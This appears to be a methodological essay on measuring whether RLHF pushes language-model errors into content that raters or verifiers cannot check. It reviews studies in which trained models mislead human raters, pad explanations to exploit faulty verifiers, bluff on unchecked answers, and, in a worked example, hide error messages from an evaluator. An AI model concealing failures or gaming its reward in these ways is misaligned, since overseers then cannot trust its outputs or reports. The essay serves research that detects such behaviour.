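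Suppose a researcher knows that raters miss 20% of errors in half of all kinds of content and 60% in the other half, but not which kinds are which. The researcher picks a kind at random and checks how a rater handled one error in it. If the rater missed the error, the probability that this is one of the harder kinds rises from 50% to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

If the rater caught the error, the probability that the content is unverifiable falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. Two independent misses would raise it to 90%. Caught errors are therefore evidence, just as missed ones are. But they make no difference under a rule that calls a kind of content unverifiable if a rater missed even one error in it, so content with one missed error would get the label even if raters had caught nineteen others.

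The rule can still be a legitimate starting point, as the seeds in the maze were. Suppose raters with three minutes each miss an invented quotation from a long report, and the researcher provisionally labels quotations from long documents as hard to check. The researcher then collects other errors in such quotations and confirms them with a gold label. The gold label has the same role as Meehl's separate test of what rats can learn, because it establishes that a stronger check can find the errors. New raters then judge these new errors under the same conditions, along with errors in other kinds of content.

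The label has made a prediction that could fail. In the example with miss rates of 20% and 60%, a kind of content labelled after one missed error should have an average miss rate among new raters of

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%,

compared with 40% for all kinds together. If raters actually miss 40% of errors in every kind, the new raters should do no worse in the labelled content than elsewhere, and the researcher should drop the label. This prediction corresponds to the Weak Law of Effect. The counterpart of the Strong Law would be that every missed error lies in content that is generally hard to check. That is probably false, since raters sometimes accept a wrong sum that they could have checked in seconds.

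This test requires a label that applies to a kind of content, not only to the claims that prompted it. A researcher can use the label "quotations from long documents" to choose quotations that no rater has seen yet, but cannot use "claims in which a rater missed an error" to choose new claims to test.

The researcher also has to state the conditions in advance. Sunflower seeds strengthen a response in a hungry rat but have little effect on one that has just eaten, so Meehl made the feeding schedule part of the law. A claim about what raters miss likewise has to specify their time and tools. If new raters catch invented quotations because they have a searchable copy of the report, this doesn't refute a claim about raters without one. But a researcher who brings up such differences only after a prediction fails can protect any label from refutation, much as Thorndike's group protected their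 view of punishment by supposing that the click was a reward.

Even a label that passes the test explains little by itself. Roffé and Ginnobili discuss Elliott Sober's view that the principle of natural selection is true independently of evidence, like the statement that substances with a dormitive virtue make people sleep, although applying it to a particular case requires evidence. Similarly, the meaning of verifiability implies that raters tend to miss errors in content where errors are hard to detect, but it takes evidence to establish which kinds of content these are. To explain why quotations are among them, a researcher needs to identify an underlying property, such as the time it takes to find a quoted passage in a 200-page report.

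### Hard to check and often wrong

If new raters also miss an unusually large share of new errors in quotations, the researcher has good evidence that quotations are hard to check. This does not show that the model gets quotations wrong more often, because the miss rate measures only the share of errors that raters overlook.

Consider two models whose errors in each kind of content are equally hard to notice.

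| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in quotations | 5% | 15% |
| Error rate in sums | 15% | 5% |
| New raters' miss rate in quotations | 60% | 60% |
| New raters' miss rate in sums | 20% | 20% |

The new raters get the same results with both models, confirming that quotations are harder to check than sums. Yet the concentration claim is false of model A and true of model B. More raters would make the miss rates more precise but would not show which model the researcher has.

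To compare the model's error rates in quotations and sums, the researcher needs gold labels for a fresh sample of both, including the correct ones. The researcher can sort this sample by the provisional label because that label came from other errors, so the error rate in quotations could still turn out to be higher or lower than in sums.

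## What construct validity requires of a verifiability measure

Sorting a fresh sample by a provisional label tests the concentration claim only if the label captures verifiability. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. They needed it for tests of qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly and compare with a score. Verifiability has the same problem, because nobody can observe a rater's chance of catching an error in a correct sentence.

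### Three accounts of validity

Meehl had defended concepts known by their effects, and he and Lee Cronbach later described how to test a measure of one. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and expect test scores to reflect. They imagine a test, X, on which students' scores correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But once a researcher says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and more evidence becomes relevant. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and scores are almost unrelated to career aims, anxiety is the better interpretation.

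On this account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that link it to other constructs and, at some points, to observations. A network for verifiability could be small. Raters should miss more errors in claims that take longer to look up, and fewer when they have more time or a searchable copy of the source. Each of these predictions could turn out to be false, and a measure of verifiability gains support when its results match them.

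A measure may end up more trustworthy than the observations it was first based on. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Now they trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Similarly, researchers might base a rule for judging verifiability on a handful of missed errors and later use that rule to justify calling one of those misses a fluke.

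Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two ways a measure can fall short. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the concept, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. A rule that judges verifiability only by whether the rater has the source is too narrow, because a rater can have the source and still lack the expertise to see that a conclusion doesn't follow from it. A measure can also be too broad and measure something outside the concept, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a test of subject knowledge may require so much reading that poor readers get low scores whatever they know.

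Asking people how easy an answer is to check could produce a measure that also captures other qualities of the answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators scored four chatbots' answers on separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and depth, but they often conflated the criteria. They also tended to prefer longer answers with more references, whether or not the references were relevant or credible. Three evaluators from one research team can't show how common this is, but a verifiability score from people who judge this way could easily reflect an answer's length.

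In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. According to Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, no definition of validity has the agreement of everyone in the debate.

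### Predicting misses and explaining them

For verifiability, the disagreement is over whether a measure only has to predict which errors raters miss, or whether low checkability must also cause the misses. If a researcher uses the misses themselves as scores, the definition of validity from Borsboom and colleagues requires that low checkability cause them, so misses that come from boredom would not count.

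Suppose raters miss 60% of the errors in claims full of technical terms and 20% of the errors in other claims, because the technical claims come from a long report that the raters have only on paper. The number of technical terms in a claim then predicts misses well. When the raters get a searchable copy, they miss 20% of the errors in both groups. The number of technical terms hasn't changed, so it still predicts a difference between the groups. An estimate of the time needed to look up each claim would have fallen for the technical claims, and so would have predicted the change.

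Cronbach and Meehl would not accept the count of missed errors as a measure of verifiability either. They distinguish predicting an outcome from measuring a construct, and they value evidence that a measure responds as expected to an experimental change. The accounts still differ on whether validity consists in fitting a well-supported network or in a causal fact that such evidence may or may not reveal.

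The evidence needed to validate a verifiability measure depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Training rewards an error whenever raters accept it, whether they lacked the source or were bored. A measure that predicts misses under the training conditions is therefore enough to test whether training moves errors towards content where raters miss them. But saying that raters *could not check* the content is a causal claim, and recommending a searchable copy of the source as the remedy depends on one too. Both require an experiment that changes what raters can check.

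### Scoring every claim without knowing the errors

To compare error rates, a researcher needs a measure that scores correct claims as well as wrong ones. The label "a rater missed an error here" applies only to wrong ones. A rule based on the time a claim takes to check can score both, but the score shouldn't depend on whether the claim is correct. Suppose the people applying the rule record how long they take to look up each quotation in a 200-page report, reading one page a minute. They find a genuine quotation after about 100 minutes on average, but they have to read all 200 pages to establish that an invented one isn't there. Invented quotations would then seem twice as hard to check, simply because they are wrong. The rule should instead use the 200 minutes needed to rule a quotation out, which is the same for both.

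Coders should also not know which claims are wrong or which ones the raters accepted. This prevents what psychologists call criterion contamination. McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines a criterion as the standard against which a test is evaluated, and contamination means that the test and the criterion are not independent. In a typical case, a company checks whether an aptitude test predicts job performance, but the supervisors who judge performance have already seen the test scores. With verifiability, the influence more often runs the other way, because knowing the errors affects how coders judge verifiability.

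Letting gold labels influence how even a few claims are coded can have a large effect on the measured error rates. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong in each group, with 70 errors in 700 checkable claims and 30 in 300 uncheckable ones. A coder who has seen the gold labels decides that 14 of the 70 errors must have been hard to spot and moves those claims to the uncheckable group. The error rate is now 14% in the uncheckable group (44 of 314) and 8% in the checkable group (56 of 686).

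Oliveira and colleagues had their two analysts score the chatbots' answers before reading the evaluators' comments, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. Blinded coders may still notice errors themselves, so blind coding works best with a rule they can apply without judging whether the claim is true.

### Reliability

A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result when someone repeats it. Unreliable coding hides real differences. Suppose a model errs on 20% of uncheckable claims and 10% of checkable ones, the two groups are equal in size, and the coder puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong one. The claims that the coder calls uncheckable then have an error rate of

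0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%,

and the others have a rate of 12%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If the coder merely guessed, it would disappear. A study that finds no concentration therefore means little unless the coding was reliable. Two coders who each made such mistakes independently would agree on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of claims, which should alert the researcher.

Low agreement among the people labelling data is stronger evidence against a measure's validity than high agreement is for it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Two annotators who treat every claim with a reference as checkable will agree perfectly even if half the references are fake. Teams can also increase agreement in ways that reduce validity. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues that a team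 coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes labelled longer stretches of text to increase agreement, but then could not count how often speakers repeated a stereotype.

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They found that teams rely mainly on agreement between annotators. They cite a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported whether annotators gave the same labels on a second occasion. Eight of the interviewees informally checked whether some of the labels seemed right, but none reported testing whether the labels also tracked some unrelated concept. Ten interviews can't establish how common each practice is, although the count of papers also suggests that checks beyond agreement are rare. Psychologists have often neglected such tests too. Schimmack writes in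 *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Other raters and other errors

Any measure of verifiability should predict which new errors new raters will miss. If the original raters judge the new errors, the measure may capture only their blind spots, such as a group of lawyers' habit of never checking sums. If new raters judge the original errors, it may capture something peculiar to those errors.

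A verifiability measure should not predict raters' misses too well, however. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an item on an intelligence test would be suspect if it correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. Whether raters miss an error depends partly on luck. Suppose they miss 60% of errors in hard-to-check content and 20% in easy-to-check content, and each kind has the same number of errors. Even someone who knows which content is hard to check can do no better than guess "missed" for every error in it and "caught" for the rest, which will be right 60% and 80% of the time, or 70% overall. If a measure predicts nearly every miss, somebody has probably used the misses to construct it.

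### Difficulty as a rival explanation

Content that is hard to check, such as an obscure date in an archive, may also be hard for the model. In the following example, the model gets 20% of obscure facts and 5% of familiar facts wrong, whether or not raters can check them.

| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 20 errors in 100 claims (20%) | 80 errors in 400 claims (20%) |
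| Familiar facts | 20 errors in 400 claims (5%) | 5 errors in 100 claims (5%) |
| All claims | 40 errors in 500 claims (8%) | 85 errors in 500 claims (17%) |

The concentration claim is true of this model, since its error rate is 17% in uncheckable content and 8% in checkable content. But the gap exists only because most of the uncheckable claims concern obscure facts. A supposed measure of verifiability that separated obscure facts from familiar ones would show a larger gap, 20% against 5%, even though it measured obscurity rather than verifiability.

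Researchers need discriminant evidence, Messick's term for evidence against rival interpretations of a measure. They can compare claims that are equally difficult for the model. The measure passes only if raters still miss a larger share of the errors in the claims it classes as uncheckable. Whether the model also errs more often in those claims is a separate question.

Difficulty also needs an independent measure. If a researcher calls a claim difficult because the trained model got it wrong, then all the difficult claims are wrong and all the easy ones are right, so comparing claims of equal difficulty could not show any effect of checkability. The model's error rate before any training on ratings is a better measure. Even in a before-and-after comparison, though, difficulty can remain a rival explanation, as the faulty training set-up of Wen and colleagues illustrates.

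The sample must also include enough claims of two kinds: those about obscure facts that raters can check, and those about familiar facts that they can't. Without both kinds, two cells of the table would be empty, and no analysis could separate the two explanations.

### A result that would refute the claim

Researchers should state in advance what result would count against the concentration claim. The claim that errors "tend to gather" in uncheckable content is too vague, because its defenders can treat even a tiny difference as support. A large sample could test the more precise claim that the error rate is at least 5 percentage points higher in uncheckable content. With 500 claims in each group and error rates near 10%, chance shifts the observed difference by less than about 3.7 points from the true one in 95% of samples. An observed difference of 1 point would be good evidence against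 a true difference of 5.

When a prediction fails, a researcher can blame something other than the claim. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment tested the theory poorly. They allow researchers to revise the test or the theory, but require fresh data for the revised version. Researchers can also limit the excuses by validating the measure before testing the claim. If a verifiability measure has already predicted new raters' misses, and a large sample then shows equal error rates, blaming the measure is much less plausible than giving up the concentration claim.

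### Independence matters more than dates

A verifiability measure should be judged by whether anyone used the errors under study to construct or choose it, rather than by when researchers wrote it down, even though outsiders can easily check the date. Philosophers have a related dispute about theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory was built to fit it. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), denies that the order in time matters in itself.

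A measure published before the main study can still fail this test. Suppose a researcher drafts 20 rules for what counts as checkable, tries them all on 1,000 of a model's claims, and publishes the one with the largest gap in error rates before the main study begins. If each rule splits the claims in half, the model gets 10% of them wrong, and the rules are unrelated to errors and to each other, the best rule will still show a gap of about 3.5 points on average. Some of that gap will carry over if the main study includes the trial claims.

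Using only new claims would remove this effect of luck, but choosing by error rates would still favour rules that track difficulty. A rule that picks out content the model finds difficult will show a large gap in both the trial and the main study. The researcher could instead choose the rule that best predicts raters' misses and then test it on new claims.

A verifiability measure can be valid even if it is created after the raters' errors have been identified. Suppose the raters and the expert who supplies the gold labels finish their work in January. In July, a second team times how long people take to look up claims in other documents, turns those times into a rule, and applies the rule to the January answers, all without seeing the ratings or the gold labels. The rule does not depend on the gold labels, even though it was written six months after them. A plan dated before the results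 is still useful evidence of independence, because outsiders can't check everything a researcher had seen.

In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl use a climate science case to argue that a general ban on using the same data to build a model and to confirm its predictions is too crude. Some methods, such as cross-validation, reuse data but keep the two steps apart. A researcher builds a rule from nine-tenths of the claims, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has served as the test. This could work for a rule about kinds of content derived from missed errors, but not for labels on individual claims, because those labels can't be applied to new claims.

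### Content that nobody can check

An engineer with a month and the original records may be able to determine why the gates of a river barrier failed, even if a rater with three minutes can't. But perhaps nobody can determine whether one of the gates would have lasted another ten years without repairs. If no one can check such claims, no one knows how often a model gets them wrong, so the concentration claim can be tested only on content that raters can't check but a stronger checker can.

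Gold labels often cover only part of the content that raters cannot check. Harvey and colleagues observe that if the truth were available for every item, nobody would need annotation. Two of their interviewees stressed that the items with gold labels must be representative, because otherwise some kinds of mistake will always go unnoticed. Suppose the engineer can get gold labels for only 70 of 100 claims that raters could not check, and 7 of those 70 claims are wrong. The error rate is 10% among the labeled claims, but for all 100 it could be anything from 7% to 37%, depending on the other 30. If the error rate in checkable content is 12%, the labeled claims are evidence against the view that errors are concentrated in uncheckable content, but the full set could still support it.

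People can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Harvey and colleagues give the example of an annotator labelling a photograph of a tree as a strawberry. Contradictions can also reveal errors. If a model answers the same 100 questions twice and contradicts itself on 30, at least 30 of its 200 answers (15%) are wrong, even if nobody can say which. The true number may be higher, because this count leaves out any question on which the model made the same mistake twice.

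## Experiments that fix in advance what can be checked

Researchers can avoid arguing about what a rater could have checked by deciding it before the model produces any of the output under study. They do this by withholding a document, limiting the time, or leaving part of the answer out of the reward. The best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch followed this design only in part.

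### Raters with three minutes or ten

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks and had people judge the results. In one task, the model read a passage from QuALITY, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems, which had about 34 tests each on average.

The researchers hired 35 raters online to judge answers to the questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each rater had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. The raters earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

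| Task | Reward during training | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of people's verdicts on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions | A model of people's general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Raters approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Each miss rate comes from roughly 100 questions that both versions got wrong, and chance would rarely produce a gap of even 18 points in a sample that size. Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model, using the full three minutes on both versions' answers and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes when judging the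 trained model, although with so few people this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels. Correctness then improved, and the miss rate rose much less. This suggests that faults in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more convincing. But on the question-answering task, this training gave the model no reason to write good arguments, and raters often answered "not sure" when the arguments were unconvincing. The researchers counted "not sure" as not accepting the answer, so part of the difference in miss rates may be due to poorly written arguments.

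### What could serve as a measure of verifiability

Three quantities in the experiment might serve as measures of how checkable the output was. Of these, most readers remember the miss rate, which is measured after the fact and doesn't show where the errors are.

The reward for programs comes closer to a measure fixed in advance. In a pilot study, the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest available tests. They ranked the tests by how many sample programs from the model before RLHF could pass them. This divides a program's behaviour into a small part that affects the reward and a much larger part that doesn't, and the trained model's errors did not influence the division.

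The division also roughly matches what raters check. Passing the two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two raters. Passing the full suite had a correlation of only 0.49.

Choosing the tests that the earlier model usually passed does create a difference in advance, however. That model must fail the two rewarded tests less often than the others, because this is how the researchers selected them. Finding more failures on the unrewarded tests after training would therefore prove little. The comparison has to include the failure rates before training, as in this invented example:

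| | Fails rewarded tests | Fails other tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| After training, outcome A | 5% | 50% | 45 points |
| After training, outcome B | 5% | 60% | 55 points |

The gap widens in both outcomes. In outcome A, training fixed errors that the reward could detect and left the rest alone. It made the unrewarded behaviour worse only in outcome B. Wen and colleagues' main results count whole programs as right or wrong, so they don't distinguish between these outcomes. One of their examples looks like outcome B. The trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full suite, while the earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full suite. The researchers picked it to illustrate how a program can mislead, so it may not be typical.

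The remaining candidate is the structure of the code. After RLHF, wrong programs contained fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and had higher cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate routes through a program. A computer can calculate both for any program, right or wrong, without a rater. Tangled code is plausibly harder to check, and some raters who couldn't follow it fell back on writing tests. But Wen and colleagues did not establish that raters miss more errors in complex programs than in otherwise similar simple ones, so complexity can't yet be used to measure how hard a program is to check.

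### The missing stories

The experiment with questions had a more serious problem. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on it and noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. They examined the original code and found two reasons, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts.

The reward models scored each answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument. They never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training received only the story's opening, because the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The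 estimate was 86–88%.

A model that can't know the answer can gain reward only by arguing well for a guess. Chandna and colleagues fixed this by giving the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment, it went from about 52% to about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two options.

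They tested only one of the three experiments this way, the one with the general reward model. They did not repeat the study with human raters, so the miss rate after the repair is unknown. They also did not retrain the model with the task-specific reward, although that reward model lacked the story too. In the programming experiment, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each solution to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be another explanation for the missing helper functions.

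In one experiment, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the pattern they had set out to explain, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, disappeared. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. Since it disappeared while the text was still missing, the choice of model or the order of reasoning and answering must also have mattered.

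Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story. They also said that they had never explicitly rewarded deception, and that developers with less computing power often shorten texts. Chandna and colleagues answered that the published paper mentions none of this, and that the earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

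Both sides can agree that the experiment wasn't circular in what it withheld. The code removed the story from the reward model before training, without regard to which answers would turn out wrong. But it also kept most of the story from the model, and this gives the errors a rival explanation. Separating the two requires four conditions:

| | Reward depends on the correct answer | Reward cannot depend on the story |
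|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole story | Repaired experiment: accuracy rises from 49% to 72% | Not tested |
| Model reads only the opening | Training on gold labels, if Wen and colleagues shortened the stories there too: accuracy rises | Original experiment: accuracy stays near 50% |

The untested condition, in which the model reads the story but the reward does not depend on it, matters most for the concentration claim. The model could answer correctly in this condition, so if its accuracy fell, the cause could not be a lack of information.

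### An evaluator who sees part of what happened

Lang and colleagues model this case mathematically. The AI system has access to the full state of its environment, while an observation function determines what the evaluator sees in each state. This function is part of the description of the environment, so what the evaluator can see is fixed before the system acts.

For each sequence of events, G is again its true value and G_obs the value that the evaluator infers. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of mistake:

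- overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

They then compare a system trained on G_obs with the best possible system. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained system has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. In *overjustification*, it has a lower average underestimation error but achieves less true value, because it puts too much effort into making its good work visible.

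Their software example shows when an assistant benefits from hiding a failure. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error message −1, and a failure with a hidden message −2. An attempt succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluator who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure, and assigns probability p to a hidden failure. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −2p.

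1. If the assistant leaves messages visible, its average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and the evaluator sees it correctly.
2. If it hides error messages, its true average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2.
3. To the evaluator, however, hiding looks worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (−2p) = 0.6 − 0.8p.
4. Hiding looks better than honest logging if 0.6 − 0.8p > 0.2, which means p < 0.5.

With p = 0.25, the evaluator values the hiding assistant at 0.4, twice as much as the honest one, and training teaches the assistant to hide failures. With p = 0.75, the evaluator values the hiding assistant at 0, and training favours visible messages. The evaluator sees equally little in both cases and differs only in how suspicious it is of an empty log. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of the example, the behaviour switched exactly where they had calculated it would.

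In their second example, the default log shows nothing after a success, and the assistant can choose to print a long report that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator distrusts an empty log, training favours the long report. This wastes the user's time, so partial observation can do harm even when the assistant hides nothing and the overestimation error is zero.

The theorem that at least one of the two faults must appear is weaker than the concentration claim. It holds even if overjustification is the only fault, and it compares the trained system with an ideal one rather than comparing error rates in visible and hidden content. It also assumes unlimited feedback from an evaluator whose beliefs follow a fixed rule, whereas real raters might grow suspicious of empty logs after discovering a few hidden failures.

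### Checkers with a known fault

Two experiments from late 2026 replace the human evaluator with a verifier, a program that computes rewards. The researchers chose the verifier's faults, so they can compare the reward with the truth exactly, but the experiments can't show what people overlook.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. Because only 124,416 combinations were possible, a computer could work out every smallest set of features that was enough to settle each decision. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that are relevant) with recall (the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites):

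score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives both explanations the top score.

The researchers built seven verifiers, each with a fault at one known stage. To measure the faults without using any model, they wrote explanations of known quality and calculated how often each verifier preferred the worse of two, counting ties as half, which they call the selection error. They then trained the same model with each verifier for 150 steps and tested it on rules it had not seen. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

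| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (for comparison) | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
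| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Training with the sufficiency verifier produced the pattern that the concentration claim describes. The average number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, and the added features were errors of the kind the verifier could not detect. The researchers had predicted this padding before the runs.

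The verifier that checked only the decision checked none of the reasons, yet the score changed by less than the margin of error. Almost every explanation contained the right decision and so earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Errors in unchecked content reliably become more common only when they help the model earn more reward. In a repeat with another random seed, though, a model trained with this verifier finished with a score 0.094 lower than one trained with the exact verifier, about the same gap as with the sufficiency verifier. Its explanations may have drifted because nothing constrained them.

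Two other faults did little or no measurable harm. Removing one rule could change the verifier's decision on as many as 10% of requests, but the verifier still ranked most explanations in the right order. The language-model judge overrated explanations early in training, and the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit this, but this fault was also harmless.

Arunkumar and colleagues proposed that the damage is proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps from which the model learned something. Verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage, by this measure, as those that underrated them. They fitted this relation after the first set of runs, using a fresh audit on training examples (the source of the judge's 0.090). When they repeated the experiment with other software and another model, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all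 ten runs, clearly in seven. But the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size, though only for small models on one type of task.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) used a simpler verifier fault in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Their model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits, so every error it accepted was by definition in the earlier ones. The design did not determine how often the model would make such errors.

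The researchers made it easy for the model to produce wrong answers that the verifier would accept. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% were right only in the last two digits, and 40% were answers that the verifier would reject. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in full during training and used the results to correct it, 95.2% were correct.

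In a simpler simulation, correctness fell throughout training if half the accepted answers were wrong at first, but rose if only a tenth were wrong, even though the verifier had the same fault in both cases.

Moya and colleagues also proved that no one can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every answer it accepts is correct in one, while some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model learns the same things and the records are the same, however long training lasts. Detecting the errors therefore requires gold labels for at least some of the accepted answers.

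### When an unchecked answer pays better

Rewards can also determine where errors end up. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a short Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function failed, which a program could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which was rewarded without any check. Half the functions contained a bug, and answering "correct" on those was a bluff.

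Let b be the reward for answering "correct", which is not checked, r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the chance that the model's counterexample works. On a buggy function, bluffing always gets b, while an honest attempt gets pr on average. Training should therefore preserve honesty if pr > b. One of the models found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning, so r had to be more than 1/0.735 ≈ 1.36 times b.

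Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and a task where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". They called a run collapsed if the model gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the relevant problems at the end. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Many runs below 1 did, but some just below 1 recovered because the model became better at finding valid answers before bluffing took over. To test this explanation, they replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. On one set of logic puzzles with pr/b = 0.95, all four models trained with the real check recovered and ended between 68% and 85% honest, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed.

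Raising the reward for counterexamples much further shifted the errors from buggy functions to correct ones. At pr/b = 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of the correct functions "correct". They called the rest buggy, even though the check would reject any counterexample to a correct function. Rewarding honesty on buggy functions had also changed the models' answers on correct ones. Errors were now common in the answers that the program could check, contrary to the concentration claim, although the researchers had not changed what it could check.

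### Sellers who know more than buyers

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets for credence goods. These are products or services, such as car repairs or medical treatments, whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A car owner may notice whether the car runs again, but can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Surgeons may operate less readily on patients who can judge the advice, but doctors' families could also be healthier or more wary of surgery. To avoid such doubts, the economists ran a laboratory experiment with 936 participants trading as buyers and sellers, and chose what each buyer could verify.

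Every buyer had either a minor or a major problem, and only the seller learned which. The seller then chose a minor or a major treatment and charged one of two prices posted in advance. A major treatment solved both problems, while a minor one solved only the minor problem. The experiment varied four conditions in every combination:

- *Verifiability:* buyers can see which treatment they received, so sellers must charge the price of that treatment.
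- *Liability:* sellers must provide a treatment that solves the problem.
- *Reputation:* buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before.
- *Competition:* buyers can choose among several sellers.

In theory, verifiability or liability alone should be enough to get buyers the right treatment. Suppose the minor treatment costs the seller 3 and the major one 7. With verifiability, a seller who posts prices of 5 and 9 earns 2 either way and has no reason to provide the wrong treatment. At prices of 5 and 8, the seller earns 2 on the minor treatment but only 1 on the major one, so a careful buyer would expect to receive the minor treatment whichever one they need. Sellers should therefore set prices with equal profit margins to win buyers' trust. With liability alone, sellers can always charge the higher price, but they save money by providing the cheapest treatment that works, which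 is also the right one.

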